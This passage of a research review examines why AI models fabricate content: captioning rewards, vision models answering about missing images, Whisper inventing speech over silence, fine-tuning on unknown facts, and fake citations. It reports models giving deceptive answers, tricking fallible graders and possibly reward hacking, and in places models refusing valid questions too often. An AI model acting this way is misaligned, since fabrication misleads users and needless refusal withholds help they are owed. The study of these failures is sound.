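|---|---|---|
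| Before training | 8.0% | 74.2% |
| Full SARGO | 3.9% | 76.2% |
| Without the factor q | 1.7% | 58.0% |
| Without the penalty for poor coverage | 4.1% | 62.3% |
| Without the link between accuracy credit and coverage | 4.1% | 69.8% |
| Without the accuracy score | 5.6% | 77.2% |

Without q, the model wrote extremely short answers and got the best CHAIR score in the table. A developer who looked only at CHAIR would have chosen that version.

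SARGO also changes how much each word of a caption is rewarded or penalized. GRPO gives every word the same advantage, so penalizing a caption for an invented bench can also make the model less likely to mention a dog that is in the image. SARGO has the model compute each word's probability twice, once from the image alone and once with the annotations and reference captions added to the prompt. Words that become more probable with the added information are reinforced more in a good caption and penalized less in a bad one. This weighting applies only if the caption's accuracy score and overall reward are both above or both below the group's average.

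The weighting made a large difference. Plain GRPO with the same reward had a CHAIR of 7.2% and covered 71.5% of the objects, less than before training. Li and colleagues also added a loss that pulls the model toward the probabilities it assigns when it has the annotations. CHAIR then rose to 9.6%, worse than with no training.

Some improvement on AMBER's CHAIR was to be expected, since it counts much the same thing as the reward. A separate check used GPT-4 to look for errors of any kind in the model's sentences, and the error rate also fell, from 34.5% to 13.7%.

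### Questions about a missing image

If the image is missing, a model should say so. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of this in which the company removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. OpenAI classified 87% of responses from its earlier reasoning model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

OpenAI attributes part of such behavior to reinforcement learning, where a model can earn a high reward by sounding sure or tricking a fallible grader. To counter this, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on partly or wholly impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. For some of these tasks, OpenAI had removed an essential part of the user's request, such as an image. The CharXiv test closely resembles that training, so the 9% may not apply to other kinds of missing evidence.

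The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reports that GPT-5.1 tried to answer about 34% of the chart questions without images. GPT-5.2 tried to answer 88.8% of those with strict formatting rules, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% of the others. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized the formatting instruction over abstaining. A model that may output only an integer can't report that the image is missing, but that can't explain the rise from 34% to 54% on the other questions.

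In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in other companies' models. They wrote 200 questions about images in fields from medicine to geography and sent them without any images. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions benchmarks commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on a much larger set of questions.

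Benchmarks often reward answers about images the model never received. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six visual benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. GPT-5.1 usually got fewer answers right when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. So a model can score higher on these benchmarks when it answers as if it had seen the image than when it is told to guess.

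The researchers also fine-tuned a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On questions outside its training data, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. It could infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

To get a fairer test, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. GPT-5.1's accuracy on a microscopy benchmark then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That drop exaggerates GPT-5.1's dependence on text, because the filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly but could have answered from the image. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, which suggests that the wording of the remaining questions points to a wrong answer.

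*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah et al., 2026) traces the problem to the training loss. For a question Q, an answer A and an image V, the paper proves that the best model that ignores the image has a loss I(A; V | Q) higher than the best model that uses it, where I(A; V | Q) is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If nearly every question about a stop sign's color has the answer "red", the image adds almost no information, and training barely favors a model that uses the image.

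Training sets also rarely contain questions with missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't determine what a model should do with them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then averages over the images that usually accompany such a question, much as a summarizer averages over the facts an informed writer might have known.

They tested the role of training examples by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets. The middle columns show how often it answered as though the image supported the question:

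| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same subject area | Wrong image, other subject area | Declines when the image is right | Accuracy when the image is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Right images with answers | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| The same, plus blank images with refusals | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
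| Right images with answers, plus refusals of unanswerable questions about them | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| Right images with answers, plus blank and wrong images with refusals | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

The references in the second row contain no unavailable facts, and each question came with its own image, yet the model still learned to answer regardless of the image. Its accuracy also rose by seven points, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown an improvement. Filtering references therefore isn't enough to prevent fabrication. The training set also needs examples in which the evidence is missing and the right response is to decline. These examples have to resemble the gaps the model will meet, because training it to decline when the image was blank did almost nothing to make it decline when the image was wrong.

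The complete method adds an earlier stage that teaches the model to match questions with the right images. Across 15 training runs on ten models, it reduced the rate of unsupported answers when the image was blank or wrong from 45–88% to 3–18%. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the judge model flagged more answers than human annotators did.

The drawback is that the model sometimes declines to answer when the image is fine. In four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random seed, it declined 3.5% to 25% of valid questions. After training, a developer can adjust the balance between needless refusals and unsupported answers by changing the probability of the token that begins a refusal. In one run, this reduced needless refusals from 29% to 10% but raised unsupported answers from 6% to 10%.

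## Speech recognition trained on transcripts that do not match the audio

Transcripts often contain text that nobody in the recording says. Subtitles may name the speaker, credit a translator or describe a sound. A speech recognizer trained on such transcripts learns to write this text too, even when the audio gives no sign of it. The best-documented case is Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognition model. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes how it was trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet.

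### Names that a clip doesn't reveal

Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time. For training, the researchers cut recordings into 30-second segments and paired each with the part of the transcript that fell within it. Many transcripts included the speakers' names. If an interviewer introduces Dr. Patel at the start of a program and the transcript marks each of her answers "PATEL:", a model given 30 seconds from the middle has to write a name it never heard in order to match the transcript.

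Early versions of Whisper wrote speakers' names that Radford and colleagues describe as plausible but "almost always incorrect" guesses. They explain that the transcripts encouraged the model to predict a name, although it could rarely infer the name from the clip. Likelihood training had the same effect in the hospital example.

The researchers then fine-tuned Whisper briefly on the transcripts without speaker names. They report that this removed the behavior, but they don't give rates from before and after. Filtering worked much less well on the news summaries that Flores and Cohan studied. One likely reason is that a transcript without speaker names still contains every spoken word, whereas the unsupported details in a BBC introduction are part of its sentences.

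Labeling the references can also work. *Leveraging Broadcast Media Subtitle Transcripts for Automatic Speech Recognition and Subtitling* (2025) describes recognizers trained on both word-for-word transcripts and television subtitles, which can differ greatly from what people say. When a model treated the two alike, discarding subtitles that differed strongly from an existing recognizer's output helped. A model that could distinguish the two didn't need this filter, although some filtering still helped remove subtitles with wrong timings. Filippova's labels for biographies work on the same principle.

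### Sentences over silence

The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Barański and colleagues (2025) in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. The most common outputs included acknowledgments, subtitle-style phrases, fillers and imitations of animal sounds.

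Other studies of large-v3 give very different rates. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran it on 8,732 short clips of city noise and got text for 99.97% of them. For 55.2% of the clips, the whole transcript was "so". Whisper also estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, and software can use this estimate to discard the text. With that filter on, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala measured a rate of 76.1% on the same dataset. The rate also depends on whether punctuation counts as text. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested 42 clips of quiet room noise and found words in 61.9% of the transcripts, but at least a punctuation mark in all of them.

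Invented text is much rarer when people are speaking. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 segments of recorded interviews through Whisper in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed each segment twice and checked those whose transcripts differed and were longer than what the speaker had said. They found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses any invention that is identical in both transcripts.

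Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% were harmful by the researchers' definition. Some added violence. In one, a sentence about a boy taking an umbrella led to a claim that he had killed people. Others made up names, relationships or illnesses. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for other speakers. Pauses and background noise made up 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% for the others. Recordings with a higher share of these gaps were more likely to produce invented text, even after adjusting for aphasia and other differences between speakers.

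### Subtitles or a fluent decoder?

Some of the invented phrases almost certainly come from subtitles. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) quotes users who found that Whisper transcribes silence in Arabic as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" and sometimes adds a subtitle credit for the broadcaster ZDF in German. A model would not produce one particular translator's name from general knowledge of Arabic. *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* (GDELT Project) reports that the first and third large versions of Whisper both inserted requests to subscribe when transcribing a recording that never mentioned social media.

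Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on only a sample of the segments without speech, which may have made the problem worse. As an invented example, suppose 5 of every 100 silent segments have a subtitle credit as their transcript and the other 95 have no text. If the developers identify silent segments by their empty transcripts, they will keep all 5 with credits. If they keep only a tenth of the other 95, credits will accompany about a third of the silent segments in the training data, rather than 5%.

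The rival explanation is the model's design. Whisper's encoder turns the audio into a numerical representation, and its decoder writes the transcript from that representation and the text so far. The decoder is therefore also a language model, and when the audio contains little information, it may continue with likely text. The *Whisper* model card on Hugging Face, which partly reproduces OpenAI's own, gives both explanations, mentioning noisy training data and suggesting that Whisper mixes transcription with predicting the next word.

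Much of the invented text that Koenecke and colleagues found looks like a prediction of what would come next. After a speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, one transcript continued with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter," and another transcript of the same clip continued with an egg wash. Only 8% of the transcripts with invented text contained thanks to viewers, website addresses or other language typical of online videos. Stock phrases are more common when there is no speech to continue. On 4,421 real recordings without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry in Zolkepli's list of known invented phrases.

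Wang and colleagues also tested a recognizer that uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which matches short slices of sound to pieces of text or to nothing and has no decoder like Whisper's. It wrote text for only 13.52% of the city-noise clips. But the comparison doesn't isolate the decoder's effect, because this recognizer was trained mainly on established speech datasets rather than web subtitles. CTC models also need good information from the audio. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that bypassing the encoder's last block made the transcript diverge on nearly every clip, both in a CTC model and in a model of another type.

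Changes to Whisper's decoder can suppress much of the invented text. When Wang and colleagues switched off three of the 20 attention heads (parts of the decoder that relate each token to earlier ones) in every layer, the rate of invented text fell from 99.97% to 24.10%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's activations on noise that produced text with those on noise that didn't, then removed the main directions in which they differed. Across three sizes of Whisper and three sets of sounds, this cut the average rate from 31.31% to 2.44%. These experiments locate the problem in the decoder but can't settle what caused it, because the effects of training on mismatched transcripts, such as a tendency to produce subtitle credits, would also be stored in the decoder's weights.

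A cleaner test would train the same model on well-aligned and poorly aligned transcripts. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) describes a step toward this, in which researchers deliberately mismatched recordings and transcripts to create models prone to hallucination. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which presents a version of Whisper for word-for-word transcription, reports no harmful inventions on the files that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, though the model produced repetitive loops on 10. OpenAI's own updated Whisper failed on only 12 of the 187 segments by December 2023, so this result is weaker evidence for better transcripts than it seems.

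Koenecke and colleagues found that five other companies' services invented nothing comparable on those segments, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen the segments because Whisper failed on them, so the test would have missed the other services' failures on other audio. An example in *HalluAudio* (2026) suggests that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Asked what the speaker says in a clip without intelligible speech, one model answered "Thank you for watching!" and another answered "and subscribe for more videos!". Two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made up ordinary sentences about college tuition and a movie.

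Subtitles best explain the wording of the stock phrases, and the decoder is the best explanation for why invented text so often continues the conversation. If both play a part, the model needs both cleaner transcripts and examples for which the right transcript is empty.

### Training on silence alone

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. When they fine-tuned the whole decoder, the model wrote text for only 0.01% of city-noise clips. But its word error rate on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, rose from 2.12% to 100%, the score of a model that never writes anything. An empty transcript was correct for every training clip, so the model didn't need to use the audio during training.

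Adjusting only the three attention heads worked much better. The rate of text produced over noise fell to 15.51%, and the word error rate rose only to 2.19%. Freezing the rest of the decoder preserved its ability to transcribe. Audiobooks are an easy test, though, and the researchers didn't check whether the model now misses quiet or hesitant speech.

Zolkepli designed a test for that kind of loss, using 6,267 clips in 83 languages. In each clip, a synthetic voice actually says one of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. A model that has learned never to write "thank you for watching" will fail on a clip where the voice says it.

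The problem seems to appear in an existing Malay version of Whisper's smaller "turbo" model, whose developers had added audio without speech to its training data. It wrote words on 16.7% of the silent clips, compared with 61.9% for large-v3, but it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, while large-v3 recovered 69.8%. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a voice repeated a word or phrase. Zolkepli concludes that the model learned to avoid writing rather than to detect silence.

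But this model had also specialized in Malay, and the test covers 83 languages. Specialization probably accounts for much of the loss, because another Malay version of Whisper recovered even fewer phrases, 31.3%, although it still wrote words for 76.0% of clips with non-speech sounds.

### Training on silence and the same phrases spoken

To separate the effects, Zolkepli fine-tuned 33 matched pairs of large-v3 models. The two models in a pair had the same training method, number of adjustable weights and learning rate. Both trained on the same 27,868 clips with empty transcripts, plus some Malay speech and clips of repeated words. One of them also trained on 22,845 clips of a synthetic voice speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, with the spoken phrase as the transcript.

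The spoken clips change how much the model can reduce its loss by using the audio. If half the clips in a training set are silent and half contain someone saying "thank you for watching", a model that ignores the audio can at best assign each transcript a probability of 50%, for an average loss of log 2 (0.69). A model that uses the audio can bring the loss close to zero. If every clip were silent, both models could reach zero. This example applies to sound a result that Ahmed and colleagues proved for images.

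Adding the spoken phrases improved recovery in 32 of the 33 pairs. It also made the model write words on fewer of the 4,421 real recordings without speech in 31 pairs. That second result is striking because every run used 16,000 training clips, so the models with spoken phrases saw only about 7,600 silent examples, compared with 12,300 for the others. The table shows a typical pair and the two exceptions:

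| Model | Words on real recordings without speech | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, English audiobooks | Character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v3 before fine-tuning | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Typical pair, without spoken phrases | 92.5% | 59.1% | 3.5% | 53.0% |
| Typical pair, with spoken phrases | 80.7% | 79.8% | 3.5% | 46.1% |
| First exception, without | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
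| First exception, with | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Second exception, without | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
| Second exception, with | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |

In the exceptions, the models trained without spoken phrases produced less text, but they missed about half to two-thirds of what the voices said. Similarly, training a question-answering model on "I don't know" can make it abstain too often. A developer who looked only at recordings without speech would choose the model that recovers 29.2% of the phrases. Training loss would also mislead the developer, because it was usually lower for the models trained without spoken phrases, since an empty transcript is easy to predict.

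Zolkepli argues that a model needs both kinds of example to learn when to be silent, rather than simply to be silent. The pairs support this, but they don't show that the spoken clips had to contain those particular phrases, because the clips also added speech in many languages to a set whose ordinary speech was all Malay. A third version with the same amount of other multilingual speech would have separated the two explanations. The recovery figures may also be inflated, because the same speech synthesis process produced the training and test clips.

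The study is also relevant to models trained on transcripts that Whisper generated. Developers often filter out Whisper's invented sentences before training, which improves the references but can also remove the recordings from which a model could learn when to write nothing. Zolkepli argues that the new models therefore invent text as Whisper does, but doesn't test any of them. Wang and colleagues cite one such model, Distil-Whisper, as inventing less text than the original on long recordings, so filtering may help more than Zolkepli's argument suggests.

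### What still goes wrong

The model Zolkepli considers best is the first exception with spoken phrases. It wrote words on only one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%), but it still did so on 47.8% of real recordings that contained music, traffic and other sounds without speech. All 66 fine-tuned models also made more errors across the 58 languages than large-v3 did before fine-tuning, and testing only in English would have missed most of this damage.

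Developers can also put a voice activity detector in front of Whisper to remove audio without speech. But Wang and colleagues note that one such detector was right on only 61% of clips in a set of environmental sounds, so a lot of noise would still reach the model. Changing the decoder's activations can make Whisper reject real speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's milder version of this method, which acts only when Whisper's output already suggests there is no speech, rejected between 0.41% and 9.97% of LibriSpeech clips, depending on the model and test set.

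In court records or medical notes, an invented sentence may do more harm than a missed one. A developer might then prefer the second exception with spoken phrases, which produced words on half as many recordings without speech as Zolkepli's choice and recovered almost as many phrases. The developer would still need a detector or a human check, because the model produces invented words on about one in four recordings without speech.

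## Training models to answer questions whose answers they do not know

Checking whether a model can answer a factual question from memory is much harder than checking whether a clip contains speech, which a developer can do by listening. The person who writes the reference answer sees the question and perhaps an encyclopedia, but not what the model retained from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a large body of text.

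### Schulman's argument

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman discussed this problem in a 2023 talk on truthfulness, which The Decoder covered. Fine-tuning a model on the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the reference answer "Hubbard County" teaches it to state what it knows if it already knows the place, but to name a specific county without any basis if it doesn't. Schulman argued that this habit carries over to other questions.

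Changing the reference to "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem, because a model that knows where Benedict is would learn to withhold the answer. The right label depends on what the model knows, and the labeler can't see that. Schulman thought reinforcement learning could help, because it scores the model's own answers and so can teach the model when to express uncertainty.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

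Fine-tuning can't be the only cause, because a freshly pretrained model already makes up facts. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on its error rate by using the model as a classifier. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

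error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their true total probability. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training data never mention a person's birthday, no pattern separates the right date from the wrong ones, so the classifier does badly and the model must too.

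In a simplified setting, this gives the earlier rule that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts seen only once. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

Some fabrication therefore arises before any answers are graded. But the bound applies to a model whose probabilities still match the frequencies in its training text. Later training can change those probabilities, and a model that always says "I don't know" makes no factual errors.

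### Adding unknown facts to the training set

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that Schulman and others had put forward. To find out which answers a pretrained version of Google's PaLM 2 lacked, they gave it each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. By this measure, 36% of the questions asked for unknown facts, including the one about Benedict.

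Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions. Since the test answers weren't in the training set, the models had to rely on what they had learned in pretraining. The researchers used lower test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination.

The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them barely changed the results. After 50 passes, when the model had memorized everything, they did a lot of harm. A simple regression fits the results well:

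accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples).

For a training set that is half unknown, the formula predicts that learning the unknown half costs about 4 points. The measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes. Training sets made up of one kind of fact show the difference more clearly:

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy, early stop | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts, early stop | Accuracy on well-known facts, 50 passes |
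|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right before training | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Top answer sometimes right before training | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model failed on over 40% of the questions it had always answered correctly before. But the best training set contained facts that the model got right only some of the time, so limiting the references to what a model reliably knows would have been too strict.

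Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabeling the unknown half of a mixed training set as "I don't know". When training stopped early, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. By those figures, relabeling reduced right answers from 43.0% to 36.3% of all questions and wrong answers from 57.0% to 22.4%. With the relabeled data, further training no longer reduced the accuracy of the answers the model gave.

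### Guessing or forgetting?

The harm also spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training set. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for example, could make a model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without relying on its knowledge. A later study by a group that includes Gekhman points to a different cause.

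Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, first reproduced the effect in three open-weight models. In the smallest, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

The researchers then taught the model the countries of made-up places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on random labels lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale. In both cases the model knew nothing about the places beforehand and learned all the made-up facts. The difference is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning does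 its damage by teaching a habit of answering without knowledge, because that habit should have done similar harm in both cases.

With 10,000 facts each, names that mixed real and random pieces fell in between:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Drop in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
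| Name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name built from real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to a vector u for each answer. One training step on a new fact with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject by approximately

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are inside the model. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece, while learning the same about a random label hardly affects Milan.

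If this explanation is right, developers can protect the model without removing the unknown facts. Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier outputs cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

These results weaken the evidence for Schulman's argument, because much of the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured may have been forgetting. But they don't refute it. The model could answer every test question before training, so a new habit of always answering would not by itself have made it get them wrong. Testing for that habit requires questions the model could never answer.

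### What the labels teach

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, used such questions. They propose that for training questions a model can't work out, it learns the single response, or mix of responses, that gives the lowest total loss across them. The model would then fall back on that blind guess whenever a question is unfamiliar. This is the same averaging as in the hospital example, with the model's memory in place of the newspaper article.

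In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. The correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters for familiar questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the model still favored the correct letter when the material was familiar, but its answers approached an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

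They also trained the model on trivia questions with three sets of labels. When every training question had its true answer as the label, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions had "I don't know" as the label, the model said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels went to random questions, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones. So adding abstentions to the references isn't enough, and someone has to find out what the model knows before choosing which questions get them.

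Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied only the score for abstaining. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often when abstaining scored −3 and abstained more often when it scored 0. Since the questions and the starting model were the same, the reward must have caused the difference.

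For longer texts, developers often use a reward model, which learns to predict how a person or a fact-checker would score an answer. It has gaps in its knowledge too. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on texts written by GPT-3.5, a model that knew things Llama 2 didn't. Many of the unfamiliar claims in those texts were true, so the reward model learned to score unfamiliar claims highly. They trained another on Llama 2's own texts, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false. Here are the shares of true claims after each kind of training:

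| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's texts | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the second reward model made at least as many true claims as the model that was only fine-tuned, and far fewer false ones. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the second reward model described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and closer to the truth.

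### Right-or-wrong rewards and refusals

Much reinforcement learning for reasoning uses a binary reward, under which abstaining never scores best. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this training affects refusals. They trained four open-weight models on about 40,000 competition math problems, then gave them questions with no answer. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

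Refusals fell for all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward. One problem in the paper asks which number was erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers, given the average of the rest. It doesn't give the starting number, so the erased number could have many values. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

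The training problems were meant to be solvable, unlike questions whose references contain facts that no reasoning could reach. Some problems were presumably too hard for the models, but refusing to answer earned no reward on any of them. The binary reward that Wei and colleagues tested had a similar effect on factual questions, so the effect isn't specific to math.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for refusing those. The figures show the results without and with the replacement:

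| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Accuracy, grade-school math | Accuracy, AMC 2023 competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

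The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, and its average refusal rate reached about 90% when they made up 30% of the training set. The drops on AMC are uncertain because they are based on only 40 problems.

Shi and colleagues take the results on factual questions as a sign that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. That is possible, but all the answerable questions in the study were math problems. A model that refused every factual question, including ones it could answer, would also have scored 99% in the third column. In a check of 300 modified problems from the training data, about 13% failed, some because they were still solvable. Those solvable problems reward a model for refusing when it shouldn't.

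### Fake citations

Scholarly references are a harder test of the incentive account, because a made-up citation looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't check it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, published his hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model. He asked twelve models 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. The models were three open-weight models, each tested after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and in its final form.

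On the questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fake citation rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% in the final models. Most of the increase across all questions came with supervised fine-tuning, which multiplied the odds of a fake citation by 10. After preference training, the odds were 17 times their level after pretraining. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards for two of the three models, left them unchanged. This pattern fits Schulman's concern about supervised fine-tuning better than it fits an explanation based on right-or-wrong rewards.

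Part of the increase, however, comes from models learning to cite. One pretrained model included citations in only 5.3% of its answers, and its final version did so in 76.3%. A model that learns the form of a scholarly answer without learning more literature will produce more fake citations even if training does not reward them.

Naboulsi did not find the steeper increase he had predicted for obscure works, where he expected the incentive to fabricate to be strongest. The odds of a fake citation rose 1.09 times as fast per stage for obscure works as for well-known ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.21. After he added three more models, the estimate was 0.93, meaning a slower rise for obscure works. This is evidence against the idea that training taught the models to fabricate selectively. It is weaker evidence about a general incentive, since a grader that never checks sources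 gives the same credit for a fake citation on any subject.

His clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. When he asked for at least two citations, the estimated rate of fake ones rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in the fine-tuned models and fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in the pretrained ones, which mostly stopped citing. When he asked for a longer answer but didn't mention sources, the fine-tuned models' rate rose to only about 45%. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, 31.9% of all answers included a citation, compared with 67.7% under a neutral prompt.

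A model's stored knowledge is the same under every prompt, so missing knowledge alone can't explain these differences. But Naboulsi accepts that ordinary instruction-following could explain them, because a model that can't retrieve two real sources can only satisfy the request by inventing them. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models he added later, also breaks the pattern. It was released as a pretrained model and gave fake citations in 47.8% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 71.7% when asked for sources.

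To test whether a careless grader would reward invented citations, Naboulsi trained a simple classifier to tell the answers of pretrained and fine-tuned models apart by the number and appearance of their citations. On a model not used in training, the classifier scored the final version's answer higher than the pretrained version's in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the difference in scores came almost entirely from that number. A grader that counted citations without checking them would therefore favor models that invent more of them, though the study has no evidence that developers used such a grader.

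The rates are uncertain. A language model with web search classified most of the doubtful cases, and in a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of the citations it labeled fake were real. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proof would require changing the reward during training. Kang and colleagues did that for short trivia questions and found a clear effect, but no comparable experiment exists in this study's setting.

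### Signals that an answer is missing

If models can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, changing the incentive would only make them refuse more of both. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that models can tell them apart. They gave ten instruction-tuned models answerable questions and three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions without a definite answer, questions about passages that didn't contain the answer, and questions with a supporting document removed. Before a model wrote anything, the researchers took the score of the most likely word to begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely word to begin an abstention.

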